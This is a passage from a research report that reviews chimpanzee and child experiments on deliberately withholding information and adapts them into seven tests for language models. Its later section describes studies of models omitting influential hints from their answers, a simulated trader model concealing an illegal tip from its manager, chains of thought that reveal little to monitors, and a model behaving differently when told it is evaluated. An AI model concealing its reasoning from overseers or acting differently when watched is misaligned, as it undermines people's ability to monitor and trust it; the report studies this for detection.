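
To test for more than habit, an experimenter can keep the dominant animal present and change only what it sees. In early tests that varied what a person could see, chimpanzees begged for food from someone with a bucket over his head as readily as from someone who could see them. But those tests required chimpanzees to cooperate with a human over food, and they usually compete with each other for it.

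*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) describes a contest for food between conspecifics, or members of the same species. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited in rooms on either side of a third room, looking in under partly raised doors. An experimenter put one piece of food in the open and another on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one.

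The experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start and made it choose before the dominant came in, so it could not just watch the dominant set off towards the visible piece and go the other way. In some trials they also shut the dominant's door, so the subordinate could not react to the dominant's behaviour. It still preferred the hidden piece. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) also describes a version with a transparent barrier. Subordinates chose equally between the two pieces in that version, though they should have preferred the food behind the barrier if they simply liked eating behind things.

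*Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare et al., 2002) reports that subordinate capuchins in the same contest also preferred the hidden food, but the preference disappeared when they had a head start and had to choose before the dominant moved. They had apparently been relying on the dominant's movements.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli failed to reproduce the chimpanzee result in 2002, and defenders of the result blamed the cramped testing area. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello supported this explanation in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, where they reproduced the preference with new chimpanzees and found that it depended on the amount of space. Without that evidence, the explanation could have been a convenient excuse. An animal that fails to withhold information in one layout may therefore still be able to do so in another.

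### What the dominant saw a moment ago

A subordinate that avoids visible food may be tracking only what the dominant can see now. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello varied what the dominant had seen earlier. They always put a single piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. The subordinate watched them do this and could see whether the dominant was looking in under the dominant's door. The experimenters then shut that door and kept it shut until the subordinate had put a hand on the floor of the middle room. When the subordinate chose, it therefore saw the same two barriers, piece of fruit and closed door in every condition.

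Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairs with 16 trials each. Eight got more of the fruit when the dominant hadn't seen it being hidden, and the ninth did equally well either way. If each of the eight had been equally likely to differ in either direction, all eight would have got more in this condition about once in 256 times. When the dominant knew where the fruit was, most subordinates sometimes stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, staring at the closed door.

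The experimenters also tested whether subordinates were still afraid because the dominant had looked threatening while it watched. They let the dominant watch them hide the fruit, then shut its door and moved the fruit behind the other barrier. If so, subordinates should have been as frightened as when the dominant also watched the move, because they had seen it watching in both cases. But they took the fruit more often when the dominant had missed the move. Their results also didn't change detectably over four sessions, so they probably weren't learning a cue during the experiment.

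In another experiment, a dominant animal watched fruit being hidden. During the next 90 seconds, the experimenters either left that animal in place or replaced it with a dominant that had seen nothing. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit when competing against the newcomer, and none got less. A rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant was there when it appeared" can't explain this, because a dominant had been there every time. The subordinates must have kept track of which dominant had been there.

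Subordinates failed one of Hare and colleagues' tests. When the researchers hid two pieces of food and let the dominant see only one, subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result. The failure doesn't support the learned-habit explanation either, because a subordinate that had learned to avoid any food a dominant had looked at should have passed easily.

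### Testing the "evil eye"

One rule still fits most of these results. Chimpanzees may learn to leave a piece of food alone in the place where a dominant has faced it. This would explain why they took the moved fruit, since the dominant had never faced it in its new place.

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, devised a game in which the "evil eye" rule, to avoid any food a competitor has seen, does not always help. Two chimpanzees faced each other across a table with three cups. The experimenter put food in two of the cups and let the subject see both pieces, but let its competitor see only one. The chimpanzees then took turns choosing a cup, and the second to choose could not see what the first had chosen. If the competitor chose first, it had probably taken the piece it knew about, so the subject should choose the other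 one. If the subject chose first, both pieces were still there, so it had no reason to prefer either. A chimpanzee following the rule would avoid the piece the competitor had seen, whether it chose first or second.

Not counting choices of the empty cup, the ten chimpanzees picked the piece the competitor didn't know about about 59 percent of the time when they chose second and 50 percent when they chose first. Eight of the ten picked it on the first trial in which they chose second. The gap is small, although nine of the ten shifted in the predicted direction. Kaminski and colleagues concede that the effect was weaker than in the earlier contests, and point out that these chimpanzees had to remember where everything was instead of looking at it. Even a small gap is hard to explain with the evil-eye rule, because the competitor had looked at the food in the same way in both conditions.

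A second game tested whether eight chimpanzees could use a competitor's false belief. The competitor saw the experimenter put a good piece of food in a cup. Then, behind a screen, the experimenter either moved the food to another cup or lifted it and put it back. Six-year-old children were more likely to go for the good food if it had been moved, since the competitor would look in the old place. The chimpanzees went for it more whenever the competitor had missed the last step, but whether it had been moved made no difference. They seemed to register that the competitor had missed something, but not to work out what it wrongly believed. Tomasello notes that some experiments on where apes look suggest an understanding of belief, but those that require them to act on another's false belief have consistently had negative results.

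An agent can withhold information without being able to plant a false belief. Keeping a rival ignorant requires some idea of what the rival has noticed, and planting a false belief may require more than that.

### Hiding a reach

In *Chimpanzees conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) let the ape control what its competitor could see, which the experimenter had controlled in the contests between chimpanzees. A human competitor sat in a booth with food on either side and could pull the food away if an ape reached for it. The chimpanzees could approach either side unseen, but then had to reach through a clear tunnel on one side or an opaque tunnel on the other. They preferred the opaque tunnel. A rule such as "don't reach when the competitor is near" does not explain this preference, because the competitor was equally near both tunnels. In a second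 experiment, the human looked away, both tunnels were clear, and one made a loud noise when it opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent one.

In a related set of tests, *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello) found that eight chimpanzees chose a route the human couldn't see, and did so from their first trials, before the tests could have taught them that it worked. Orangutans don't seem to do the same. *Gaze following* (Zeiträg, Jensen and Osvath, 2022) lists chimpanzees as passing and orangutans as failing in contests where an animal tries to steal food from a competitor. Poor self-control is unlikely to be the reason, since orangutans did at least as well as chimpanzees in a task where they had to take a small grape because a larger one would have rolled to a partner.

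The evidence about sound is mixed. *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear in a competitive situation* (Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, 2007) contradicts Melis and colleagues, although Call and Tomasello worked on both papers. The evidence about sight is much stronger.

Chimpanzees also adjust what they reveal according to what the other party wants. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see*, gave chimpanzees covered food that they could reveal or leave alone. The chimpanzees left more of it covered when they expected a human who would take it than when they expected one who would give it to them. The comparison is particularly good because general wariness of humans would have affected both conditions.

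But Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food* that the same chimpanzees did not cover food that was already in view. They withheld information by leaving things as they were, without actively concealing anything. One possible reason is that covering food means touching it without grabbing it, which is hard for a hungry ape.

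Kaufhold and colleagues tested the effect of self-control with a tilting channel that carried food to one of two places. Only the subject could reach the first place, but a dominant chimpanzee could also reach the second. The subject could pull one rope to tilt the channel before pulling another to release the food. Over 479 trials, ten chimpanzees redirected the food 25.9 percent of the time when it was heading for the shared place and 9.6 percent of the time when it was heading for their own. This difference was present in the first session. The chimpanzees redirected the food in 28.4 percent of trials when they started next to the tilting rope, but in only 7.1 percent when they had to pass the release rope to reach it.

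The dominant chimpanzee in this experiment could see everything, so the subjects controlled what it could reach, not what it knew. The result still matters for withholding because the subjects usually left the channel alone, even though a subject that redirected a piece of banana nearly always got it and one that let it go to the shared place got it only about a quarter of the time. An animal may be able to outmanoeuvre a rival but do so only occasionally, especially when it has to resist an impulse first.

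### What Povinelli still disputes

Daniel Povinelli accepts that chimpanzees predict what others will do, but denies that these experiments show them reasoning about what others see or know. In his view, as CARTA explains, they form abstractions about behaviour. A chimpanzee might learn that an animal that faced some food will probably go to it, without any notion that the animal saw it. He points to the chimpanzees that begged from people who couldn't see them, which an ape that really understood seeing shouldn't do.

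His objection is hard to defeat because an ape can't observe knowledge directly. Every experiment must include a visible sign of what the dominant saw, such as an open door, so a critic can always propose that the ape is following a rule about that sign. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that such rules seem ad hoc and that there is rarely any concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn them. This reply is strong when each result requires a new rule, but less convincing against Povinelli's broad version, in which one abstraction about faces and barriers covers many results.

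Karg (2015) describes an experiment in which infants tried on either an opaque blindfold or one that looked opaque but could be seen through when worn. A blindfolded adult then turned towards an object. Infants who had worn the opaque kind followed the adult's gaze less. They had never watched anyone behave differently in the two kinds, so they must have drawn on their own experience of seeing or not seeing. When Karg and her collaborators adapted the idea for chimpanzees, the chimpanzees failed a gaze-following version but succeeded in a competitive one.

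Povinelli's objection has limited bearing, though, on whether chimpanzees withhold deliberately. A chimpanzee that leaves food covered because it predicts that a rival would otherwise take it is withholding deliberately, even if it has no concept of knowledge.

### Controls that work for any agent

These controls can also be used with agents that aren't apes. The agent must first show that it has the information and can act on it openly, under conditions otherwise as close as possible to those in which it stays silent. If being observed also makes the task harder or less rewarding, the experimenter should reproduce that effect without an observer, as with the capuchins' falling food.

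The observer should be present in both conditions, which should differ only in what it has been able to find out. Replacing an informed observer with an uninformed one is better still, because the agent has to keep track of who knows what. It also helps to include a case where the observer's knowledge does the agent no harm, or where telling the observer would benefit the agent. The silence should continue in that case if it is a habit and stop if it is deliberate.

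The agent's first responses are worth analyzing separately, because later ones may reflect what it learned during the test. But early success is evidence against habit only if the situation is new to the agent. Researchers can more easily create a new situation for a zoo chimpanzee, such as a noisy tunnel, than for a language model trained on a large share of human writing.

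## Experiments in which children hide things and keep secrets

Researchers can't ask a chimpanzee what it knew when it left the food alone, but they can ask a child what he or she knows, ask again later in a different way, and compare the answers with a video recording. Language models can also answer questions, so in that respect they are more like children than apes. But speech creates a new difficulty, because a child who says something false may be mistaken or may have blurted out the first word that came to mind, and neither is a lie.

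### The forbidden toy

In 1989 Michael Lewis, Catherine Stanger and Margaret Sullivan tested whether three-year-olds would admit to doing something an adult had forbidden. Many researchers have since used versions of their procedure. Talwar, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors*, ran one with 123 children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from the experimenter and guessed what toys were from the sounds they made. After two easy toys, an assistant came in to say there was a phone call. The experimenter said she would leave the next toy on the table with its sound playing, and the child would get a prize for guessing it correctly. She told the child not to peek, then left the room for a minute while a hidden camera recorded the child. She rattled the doorknob as a warning before coming back in, then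 covered the toy with a cloth and asked whether the child had peeked. She didn't know the answer herself, so she couldn't give it away.

The camera showed that 101 of the 123 children had peeked, and age made no reliable difference. Of those who peeked, 66 of the 77 older children denied it, compared with only 9 of the 24 three-year-olds.

The children's general views about honesty poorly predicted what they did. The experimenters asked them to imagine breaking a glass that their mother had told them not to play with, and all 21 seven-year-olds said they would tell her the truth. But 16 of the 19 seven-year-olds who peeked lied about it.

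A recording can show that a child looked at a toy, but not that the child remembers looking. To deal with this problem, Alan Polak and Paul Harris left children alone with a toy guitar in 1999, encouraging some to touch it and forbidding the others. Every child who touched it with permission admitted it, while many who touched it without permission denied it. Forgetting should have been equally common in both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

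In *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements*, Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011) thought this control missed another possibility. Toddlers use "no" to express what they want before they use it to deny a fact. A child's "no" might mean "I wish I hadn't touched it". The children who had permission had nothing to regret, so they would say "yes" under this explanation too. A child who says "no" out of regret knows what happened but isn't thinking about it while answering.

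To find out when children can knowingly say something false, Ahern and colleagues invented a game for 158 children aged two to five. The children won a coin by claiming to have a picture of a bird, even when the picture in front of them showed a fish. They could see the fish, so they could hardly have forgotten it. Some questions confronted the child with the truth more directly than others. A child can answer "Do you win?" by thinking about winning, but "Do you have a fish?" is about the picture, and to answer "What do you have?" falsely, the child has to come up with the false word.

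The youngest group, aged up to three and a half, gave the answer the game required 67 percent of the time when asked about winning or losing. That fell to 53 percent when they were asked whether they had a bird or a fish, which is about what guessing would produce, and to 35 percent when they had to name the animal. The oldest group scored about 85 percent on all three questions. Only one of the 41 youngest children got every answer right, compared with half of the oldest.

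This game measures whether a child can say something false while attending to what is true, an ability children need before they can lie. Nobody in the game was trying to deceive anyone, because the experimenter had set the rule. The results suggest that a three-year-old's single "no" about a toy is weak evidence of a lie, but they don't raise the same doubt about a six-year-old's.

Some evidence also suggests that children who deny peeking could have admitted it. In another experiment, Talwar and colleagues had some children discuss lying before answering and others promise to tell the truth. Of those who had peeked, 75 percent lied after the discussion and 59 percent after the promise. If the promise caused that difference, some children who would otherwise have said "no" already had the true answer available.

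### Denying it and then naming the toy

Psychologists call it semantic leakage when a child who denies peeking at a hidden toy then says something only a peeker would know. Researchers usually test for it by asking the child to guess what the toy is. In an example Trum gave in the *McGill Reporter*, a child guesses that it is a red doggie and, when asked why, answers "Because I saw it!" *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that Angela Evans and Kang Lee tested 65 two- and three-year-olds, 80 percent of whom peeked. Of those who lied about it, 76 percent then named the toy.

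The test works only if a child who hasn't looked is unlikely to guess correctly. Talwar and colleagues used a doll of Barney, the purple dinosaur from children's television, and played unrelated music from a greeting card, so a child who hadn't peeked could name him only by luck.

Leakage is useful because it shows that a child saw the toy, remembers it and can name it, so ignorance of what was on the table can't explain the denial. It is less clear why children leak. They may not realize that giving the right name would reveal that they had looked. But the experimenter had also offered a prize for the right name, and some children may have wanted it enough to take the risk.

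Some children who peek say they don't know what the toy is. Without the recording, an observer couldn't tell them from children who never turned round. A child who gives that answer on purpose is keeping back a fact because of what the listener would infer from it, which is very close to the definition of deliberate withholding used for models.

In 2007 Victoria Talwar, Heidi Gordon and Kang Lee studied this skill in children aged 6 to 11, using the answer to a trivia question instead of a toy. About half of the children peeked at the answer and most of those denied it, but their replies to follow-up questions often gave them away. Older children kept their stories straight more often, as did children who scored higher on tests of whether they understood what one person thinks another person believes (second-order belief). This makes sense, because a child who feigns ignorance has to consider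 what the experimenter will think the child knows.

This was a correlation, and other abilities probably contribute. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, primary-school children who scored higher on a measure of planning were better at avoiding leakage. A child who can plan may simply prepare a story in advance.

Leakage therefore shows that a child had the information, but a child who leaks nothing may be either honest or a competent liar. Researchers have to take the second possibility more seriously the older the child is.

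### Misleading a competitor or shutting them out

A child can keep a sweet from a rival by lying about where it is or by sitting on the box it is in, but only the lie works by changing what the rival thinks.

Sodian (1991) compared young children's ability to deceive a competitor with their ability to physically obstruct one. Children aged three to five played a hiding game in which they could keep a reward by pointing the competitor to the wrong hiding place. Those under about three and a half consistently failed to do so, even when conditions made it easy. To check whether they didn't care about winning or hadn't understood that the competitor was against them, Sodian gave three- and four-year-olds two deception tasks, pointing to the wrong place and telling a lie, along with matching tasks in which they could physically stop the competitor from getting the reward. The children did significantly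 better at obstructing the competitor than at deceiving them, so a lack of interest in winning can't explain why they failed to mislead.

Sodian concluded that three-year-olds have trouble with the idea of a false belief. Another explanation is that small children are so used to pointing at things to show people where they are that they struggle to point at an empty place instead. Carlson, Moses and Hix tested this explanation in *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception* (1998) and found that three-year-olds often deceived when the task demanded little self-control, for instance when they could use a misleading picture. Some of the children who pointed to the right place may therefore have known what they wanted the competitor to think, but failed to resist the urge to point there. Similarly, the chimpanzees rarely redirected food when they first had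 to walk past the rope that released it.

The opposite error is to see deception where a child is only playing. Chandler, Fritz and Hala, in *Small-scale deceit* (1989), watched 50 children aged two and a half to five play a hide-and-seek board game, and argued that even the youngest used deceptive strategies to lead others into false beliefs. In 1991 Sodian and three other psychologists responded with a control, asking children to mislead a competitor in some cases and inform a collaborator in others. Three-year-olds gave misleading and helpful clues to both, though a child who meant to deceive would have no reason to mislead a collaborator. They seemed to enjoy laying trails without considering who would follow them.

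### Keeping a secret

A child who gives away a secret knows it, but it isn't obvious whether the child didn't realize that telling would spoil it, or realized this and couldn't keep quiet.

Peskin and Ardino (2003), in *Representing the Mental World in Children's Social Behavior*, had children aged three, four and five play hide-and-seek and keep a secret about a surprise. Both activities depend on realizing that other people may not know what you know. Few of the three-year-olds could do both, while most four-year-olds and almost all five-year-olds could. Children who were good at one tended to be good at the other, and to do better on tests of how well they understood other people's minds.

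Peskin and Ardino also measured executive function, the mental abilities people use to control impulses and keep track of rules. If three-year-olds tell secrets mainly because they can't stop themselves, those with better self-control should keep more of them. After accounting for age, Peskin and Ardino found no significant relationship between executive function and keeping secrets. This counts against the impulse explanation, but not decisively, because a child may do well at a laboratory game that requires self-control and still find it very hard to keep exciting news to themselves.

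Self-control did seem to matter in *Social and Cognitive Factors Associated With Children's Secret-Keeping for a Parent* (2014), a study of 107 children aged 4 to 12. A parent broke a toy and asked the child to promise not to tell. Children who promised revealed less when asked open-ended questions. Those who kept the secret even when asked about it directly had better executive function, as rated by their parents, and showed greater trust. The two studies tested children of different ages and used different measures, so they don't strictly conflict. It may also be easier to leave something out of a story than to withhold it from someone who asks about it.

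The difference between open and direct questions was especially large in *The Effects of Secret Instructions and Yes/No Questions on Maltreated and Non-Maltreated* (2017), a study of 262 children aged four to nine. Interviewers first invited the children to describe what had happened, and more than two-thirds left out a minor transgression in which a toy broke. When the interviewers then asked specifically about it, almost half of those children disclosed it, and children rarely reported a transgression that hadn't happened.

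Because false reports were rare, a "yes" was good evidence that a child remembered the event and could describe it, so ignorance doesn't explain why those children hadn't mentioned it earlier. They may have been protecting someone, or may not have thought a broken toy worth mentioning, and a direct question can't show which. It is even less informative about children who still disclosed nothing, since they might have forgotten the event or been determined not to tell.

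Asking children whether they remembered the toy breaking also led many of them, especially younger ones, to give ambiguous answers. A "no" could mean that the toy didn't break or that the child didn't remember.

### Teaching children about beliefs

Most of the evidence linking lying to understanding other minds is correlational. Children who understand beliefs better may lie more skilfully because they are older, or because they talk more with their siblings. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tried to change children's understanding directly in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to understand what people think, want and know.

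Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) describe an experiment with three-year-olds who didn't lie in a hide-and-seek game, even though they could get more for themselves by lying to an experimenter about where a sticker was. Some of the children then had training about mental states, and others about physical concepts. Those who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and were still doing so more than a month later. The other group was significantly less inclined to lie.

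The second group matters because children might start lying after several sessions with a friendly adult, whatever the sessions were about. Only the subject of the training differed between the groups, so the result is good evidence that learning about minds caused some of the lying. Because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't prove that any particular lie was deliberate.

A sceptic could still say that the training taught the children a trick, since saying "it's in the other cup" isn't a big step for a child who has learned that people look for things where they wrongly think they are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, Ding and colleagues argued that the children were not "just mechanically memorizing" what they had learned, because they quickly applied it to a new problem and continued to do so.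 That argument is reasonable, since the training was about beliefs and the test was about winning stickers. The trick would also have to include some expectation about where the other person will look, and a child who lies because of that expectation is lying deliberately, even if the expectation came from training.

It is less certain that understanding false beliefs in particular leads children to lie. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* followed 97 children for about eight months without training them. Children who understood that other people can want different things from themselves were more likely to start lying. Understanding that others may not know a fact had only a marginal effect, as did self-control, and understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. This isn't very surprising in the sticker game, because a child who realizes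 that the experimenter also wants the stickers has a reason to keep quiet about where they are.

Ding and colleagues showed that teaching children about minds can lead them to lie, but not that every child who lies must have learned about false beliefs first. Causation may also run the other way, since children got better at understanding minds when researchers trained them to deceive in a hide-and-seek game.

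### Deception at home, before children pass the tests

In the standard false-belief task, a child sees someone put an object away and leave, then sees it moved somewhere else. The child is asked where that person will look for it. Most children under four give the real location. If intentional deception requires an understanding of false beliefs, a two-year-old who says "I didn't do it" can't be deceiving anyone intentionally. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* raises this doubt about children's first lies.

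Vasudevi Reddy has disputed the starting point of this reasoning. In *Children's everyday deception and performance on false-belief tasks*, Newton, Reddy and Bull compared laboratory results with what children do at home. They followed 24 children over time and asked their mothers about deception. The number and variety of deceptions the mothers reported did not depend on whether the children passed the false-belief tasks. With only 24 children, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it would be unlikely to miss a complete change from being unable to deceive to being able to.

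More recent reports put the beginnings of deception even earlier. Elena Hoicka and colleagues asked the parents of more than 750 children under four about their children's deception, according to Nautilus' *Babies Learn the Art of Deception Before Their First Birthday* (2026). The parents' answers suggested that a quarter of children were deceiving in some way by 10 months and half by 17 months. Parents know their children well, but they interpret what they see, as field observers did with baboons. A parent may say that a baby is pretending not to hear when the parent saw only that the baby didn't turn round.

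The usual reply to Reddy is that the early cases are learned habits, or "blind" routines. A toddler may say "no" whenever an adult sounds cross because saying it has sometimes worked. This explanation fits many early denials well, and it also fits Ahern and colleagues' finding that the youngest children could rarely keep up a false claim when the question changed.

The reply explains how an early deception might come about without intent, but it doesn't show that failing a false-belief task rules out intent. The chimpanzees that failed the false-belief game could still keep a rival ignorant, and a toddler who fails the task might be able to do the same. The task may also miss some of what young children understand, because they have to follow a story and answer a question about it. Some psychologists take experiments that record where infants look as evidence that infants track other people's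 beliefs much earlier, although others explain those results by simpler rules.

To decide individual cases, Newton and colleagues looked at whether a child repeated the same simple words as a routine or varied them, an approach Ahern and colleagues also recommend. It is essentially Bennett's criterion for animals, and it doesn't depend on age or on a laboratory score. A boy who says "no" to every question about a broken cup may only have a habit. If he also pushes the pieces under the sofa and later tries to keep his father out of the room, a habit of saying "no" explains very little, because these acts have almost nothing in common except that each helps keep his father from finding out.

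## Seven tests for deliberate withholding, restated for language models

Researchers studying apes and children rarely settled a question with one observation. They used several comparisons, each to rule out an innocent reason for a silence, such as not knowing where the food was or having forgotten the toy. The same can be done with language models, and seven comparisons together address all five explanations for a missing clue. The selection of these seven and their adaptation to models are this report's own synthesis. The primatologists and psychologists who designed the originals had other aims, and nobody has yet tried the whole set on a model.

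The table applies the tests to the model that switched its answer to C after reading that a colleague favoured C, and never mentioned the colleague.

| Test | Pass | Fail | What a pass excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Adding the colleague's line makes C more common over many runs | C is just as common without the line | Coincidence |
| Possession | An internal state carries the colleague's opinion as a reason for C | The line only tilts many small choices towards C | Nudge |
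| Ability to report | With no reason to hide the influence, the model credits the colleague | It doesn't credit the colleague even then | Unreportable state |
| Ability to suppress | The model can use a chosen fact and keep it out of its text | The fact slips into the text, or the model stops using it | None of the five, but a fail counts against deliberate withholding |
| Observer dependence | The model omits the colleague more often when it believes an objecting grader will read the text | It omits the colleague equally often whoever is reading | No use, and habits that ignore the reader |
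| Selectivity | The model omits a compromising clue more often than a harmless one with equal influence | It omits both equally often | No use, and a habit of omitting every clue |
| Adjustment | In unfamiliar circumstances, the model finds other ways to keep the reader from knowing | The omission continues when it is pointless, or breaks down when the wording changes | Habits that depend on familiar cues |

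A model that passes the tests of use, possession, ability to report and ability to suppress could have withheld the clue. Only the tests of observer dependence, selectivity and adjustment help show whether it did so deliberately.

### Whether the model could have withheld the clue

The test of use comes from the food contests, in which subordinates took the food openly when it was safe. The equivalent test for a model is whether the clue changed its answer. All five explanations require that it did, so passing this test rules out only the possibility that the model would have chosen C anyway.

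Even a clear pass doesn't show that the colleague's line changed any particular answer. Suppose the model chooses C in 30 percent of runs without the line and in 70 percent with it. If the line never pushes the model away from C, it made the difference in 40 of every 70 C answers given with the line, or about 57 percent. In the other 43 percent, a chain of thought that gives only the chemistry as the reason may be accurate.

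The test of possession comes from experiments in which the subordinate watched someone hide the food, and from children who denied peeking but then named the toy. For a model, an internal state has to represent the colleague's opinion as a reason for C, and changing that state should change the answer. Finding the opinion somewhere in the activations isn't enough, because the line is in the prompt and the model almost certainly represents it in some form.

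Asking a model later what it chose is an unreliable test of possession, because the model may report a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained exactly the same text up to that point, so no run could have stored a choice of its own. Yet when he asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt itself assigned a secret choice, the models put about 99.9 percent of their probability on it, which shows they could retain a choice when there was one.

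In Polak and Harris's study, children who had permission to touch a toy guitar admitted touching it, which suggests a way to test the ability to report. For a model, the matched condition might be a prompt saying that graders welcome advice from colleagues and want to know what helped.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer text, so the same run shows that it could put the hint into words. In another 11.8 percent, the model acknowledged the hint in neither, so only a matched case can show whether it could have.

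A model can pass this test by guessing. If asked to list its influences, it can reread the question, find the line about the colleague and cite it, as any reader could. The experimenter should include questions on which the line made no difference. A model that credits the colleague just as often on those questions isn't reporting what happened. The interviewers who asked children about a broken toy had a similar check, since children rarely reported a transgression that hadn't occurred.

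The matched prompt may also change more than the motive for hiding. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it so hard to make Gemini say it wasn't Qwen that they thought the prompt had changed what it believed, rather than led it to lie. Similarly, praise for colleagues' advice in a prompt may turn that advice into a reason for C, when it would otherwise be only a nudge.

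An agent that can't hold information back would fail the test of ability to suppress. Some children can't keep quiet even when they want to, and chimpanzees rarely redirected food if they first had to pass the rope that released it. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compares OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with a version whose chain of thought is easier to control. When told to hide something, the controllable version often gave a monitor almost no evidence, while the original remained fairly easy to monitor. The controllable version also tended to complete side tasks without mentioning them, even when it wasn't told to hide anything. So a model that is able to suppress information may still leave things out without intending to hide them.

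In one test that Smith and colleagues describe, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, demands a single letter in reply, and says that the correct answer will help them make a bioweapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that its reply was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, since it revealed what it was doing. But they also mention that it may have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to suppress the explanation, like the child who denies peeking and then names the toy. To choose between these possibilities, a researcher could separately test whether Gemma can withhold an explanation when told to.

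Failing this test is not conclusive either. Telling a model not to mention something puts the forbidden topic in the prompt, which may make it harder to avoid. A model hiding its abilities might also fail on purpose.

Researchers can easily call an omission suppression before they have shown that it was deliberate. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints in their chains of thought but not in their answer texts, and concluded that awareness was "systematically suppressed" in the answers. But an answer that summarized the reasoning with no motive to conceal anything would leave out much the same information.

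### Whether the omission depended on the reader

The experimenter should keep the question and the clue the same and change only what the prompt says about the reader, just as the best food competition experiments changed only what the dominant animal had seen.

Shkolnikov came close to this with the simulated stock trader that receives an illegal tip. He told the model either that its manager knew nothing about the source of the trade or that she had already seen the tip. He then asked whether the model had received non-public information before the announcement, and measured how strongly it favoured the false answer, "no". When no money was at stake, Gemma's preference for "no" was 33 percentage points stronger if the manager didn't know than if she did, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. A model that left the tip out because it was redundant should have favoured "no" more when the manager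 had already seen it.

But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 on negatively framed ones. The experiment also concerns a denial in reply to a direct question, which differs from an omission from a chain of thought.

Being watched can also change the task. A prompt that mentions a strict grader might make the model write more formally and stick to the chemistry, regardless of what the grader would think of the colleague. As with the capuchins, the experimenter could control for this, here by asking for the same formal style in both conditions.

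Selectivity has been tested in children, who denied touching the toy guitar only when it was forbidden, and in chimpanzees, which left food covered more often when the human present would take it. To test a model, the experimenter needs two clues that influence its answer equally. For example, one might attribute answer C to the published solutions and the other to a stolen answer key. Neither clue helps explain the chemistry, so if the model leaves clues out only for that reason, it should omit both equally often.

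It is hard to find two clues that differ only in how compromising they are. Training may have taught a model to avoid the subject of theft, and it would then omit the stolen key without representing anyone's reaction. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the models with the largest gaps between chain of thought and answer text had the most extreme gaps for hints labelled "unethical" and "consistency". An unethical hint sounds like something a model might deliberately hide, but a consistency hint doesn't, so the pattern could have another cause.

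The test of adjustment draws on Bennett's idea that an animal shows insight when it reaches the same result by many different movements. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining the same way, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. For a model, the experimenter could tell it that the grader will ask directly about outside influences, or that the grader has a log showing that the colleague's line changed the answer. A model that was deliberately concealing the influence would need a cover story in the first case and would have no reason to omit the colleague in the second. A model with only a habit of omission would probably write the same chain of thought in both.

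*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a trained behavior that fails this test. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "REFUSE" when the prompt said it was under evaluation and "COMPLY" when the prompt said it was in ordinary use. With the wording used in training, the model gave the right label every time, even for new questions. He then reworded the two situations in 2,880 prompts, and the model gave the right label in only 15.9 percent of them and no valid label in two-thirds. Nearly all the valid labels were "REFUSE", which it gave 458 times for evaluation and 501 times for ordinary use.

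That habit was easy to expose because he had trained it on only two prompts. Training on thousands of varied prompts could produce a habit that persists when the prompts are reworded, and perhaps nobody outside the developer knows which circumstances are new to a model. Santos-Grueiro also proves that if two systems behave identically in every situation tested and differently elsewhere, no test confined to those situations can tell them apart. Testing a new situation rules out some explanations, but others will always fit the results.

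Failing the test can mislead too, because a model may want to keep a reader ignorant but not know how to do it in a new setting. Shkolnikov's trader failed in a more informative way. When concealing the tip protected its gains, telling it to maximize returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. If it was concealing the tip for the money, the same instruction should have made it more candid when concealment would cost it those gains, but concealment still rose, by 3 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because his checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short. If it holds up, the instruction increased concealment at least partly because the models associate profit-seeking traders with hiding tips.

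### How much one comparison is worth

Observer dependence can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

D = P(omit | used, watched) − P(omit | used, unwatched)

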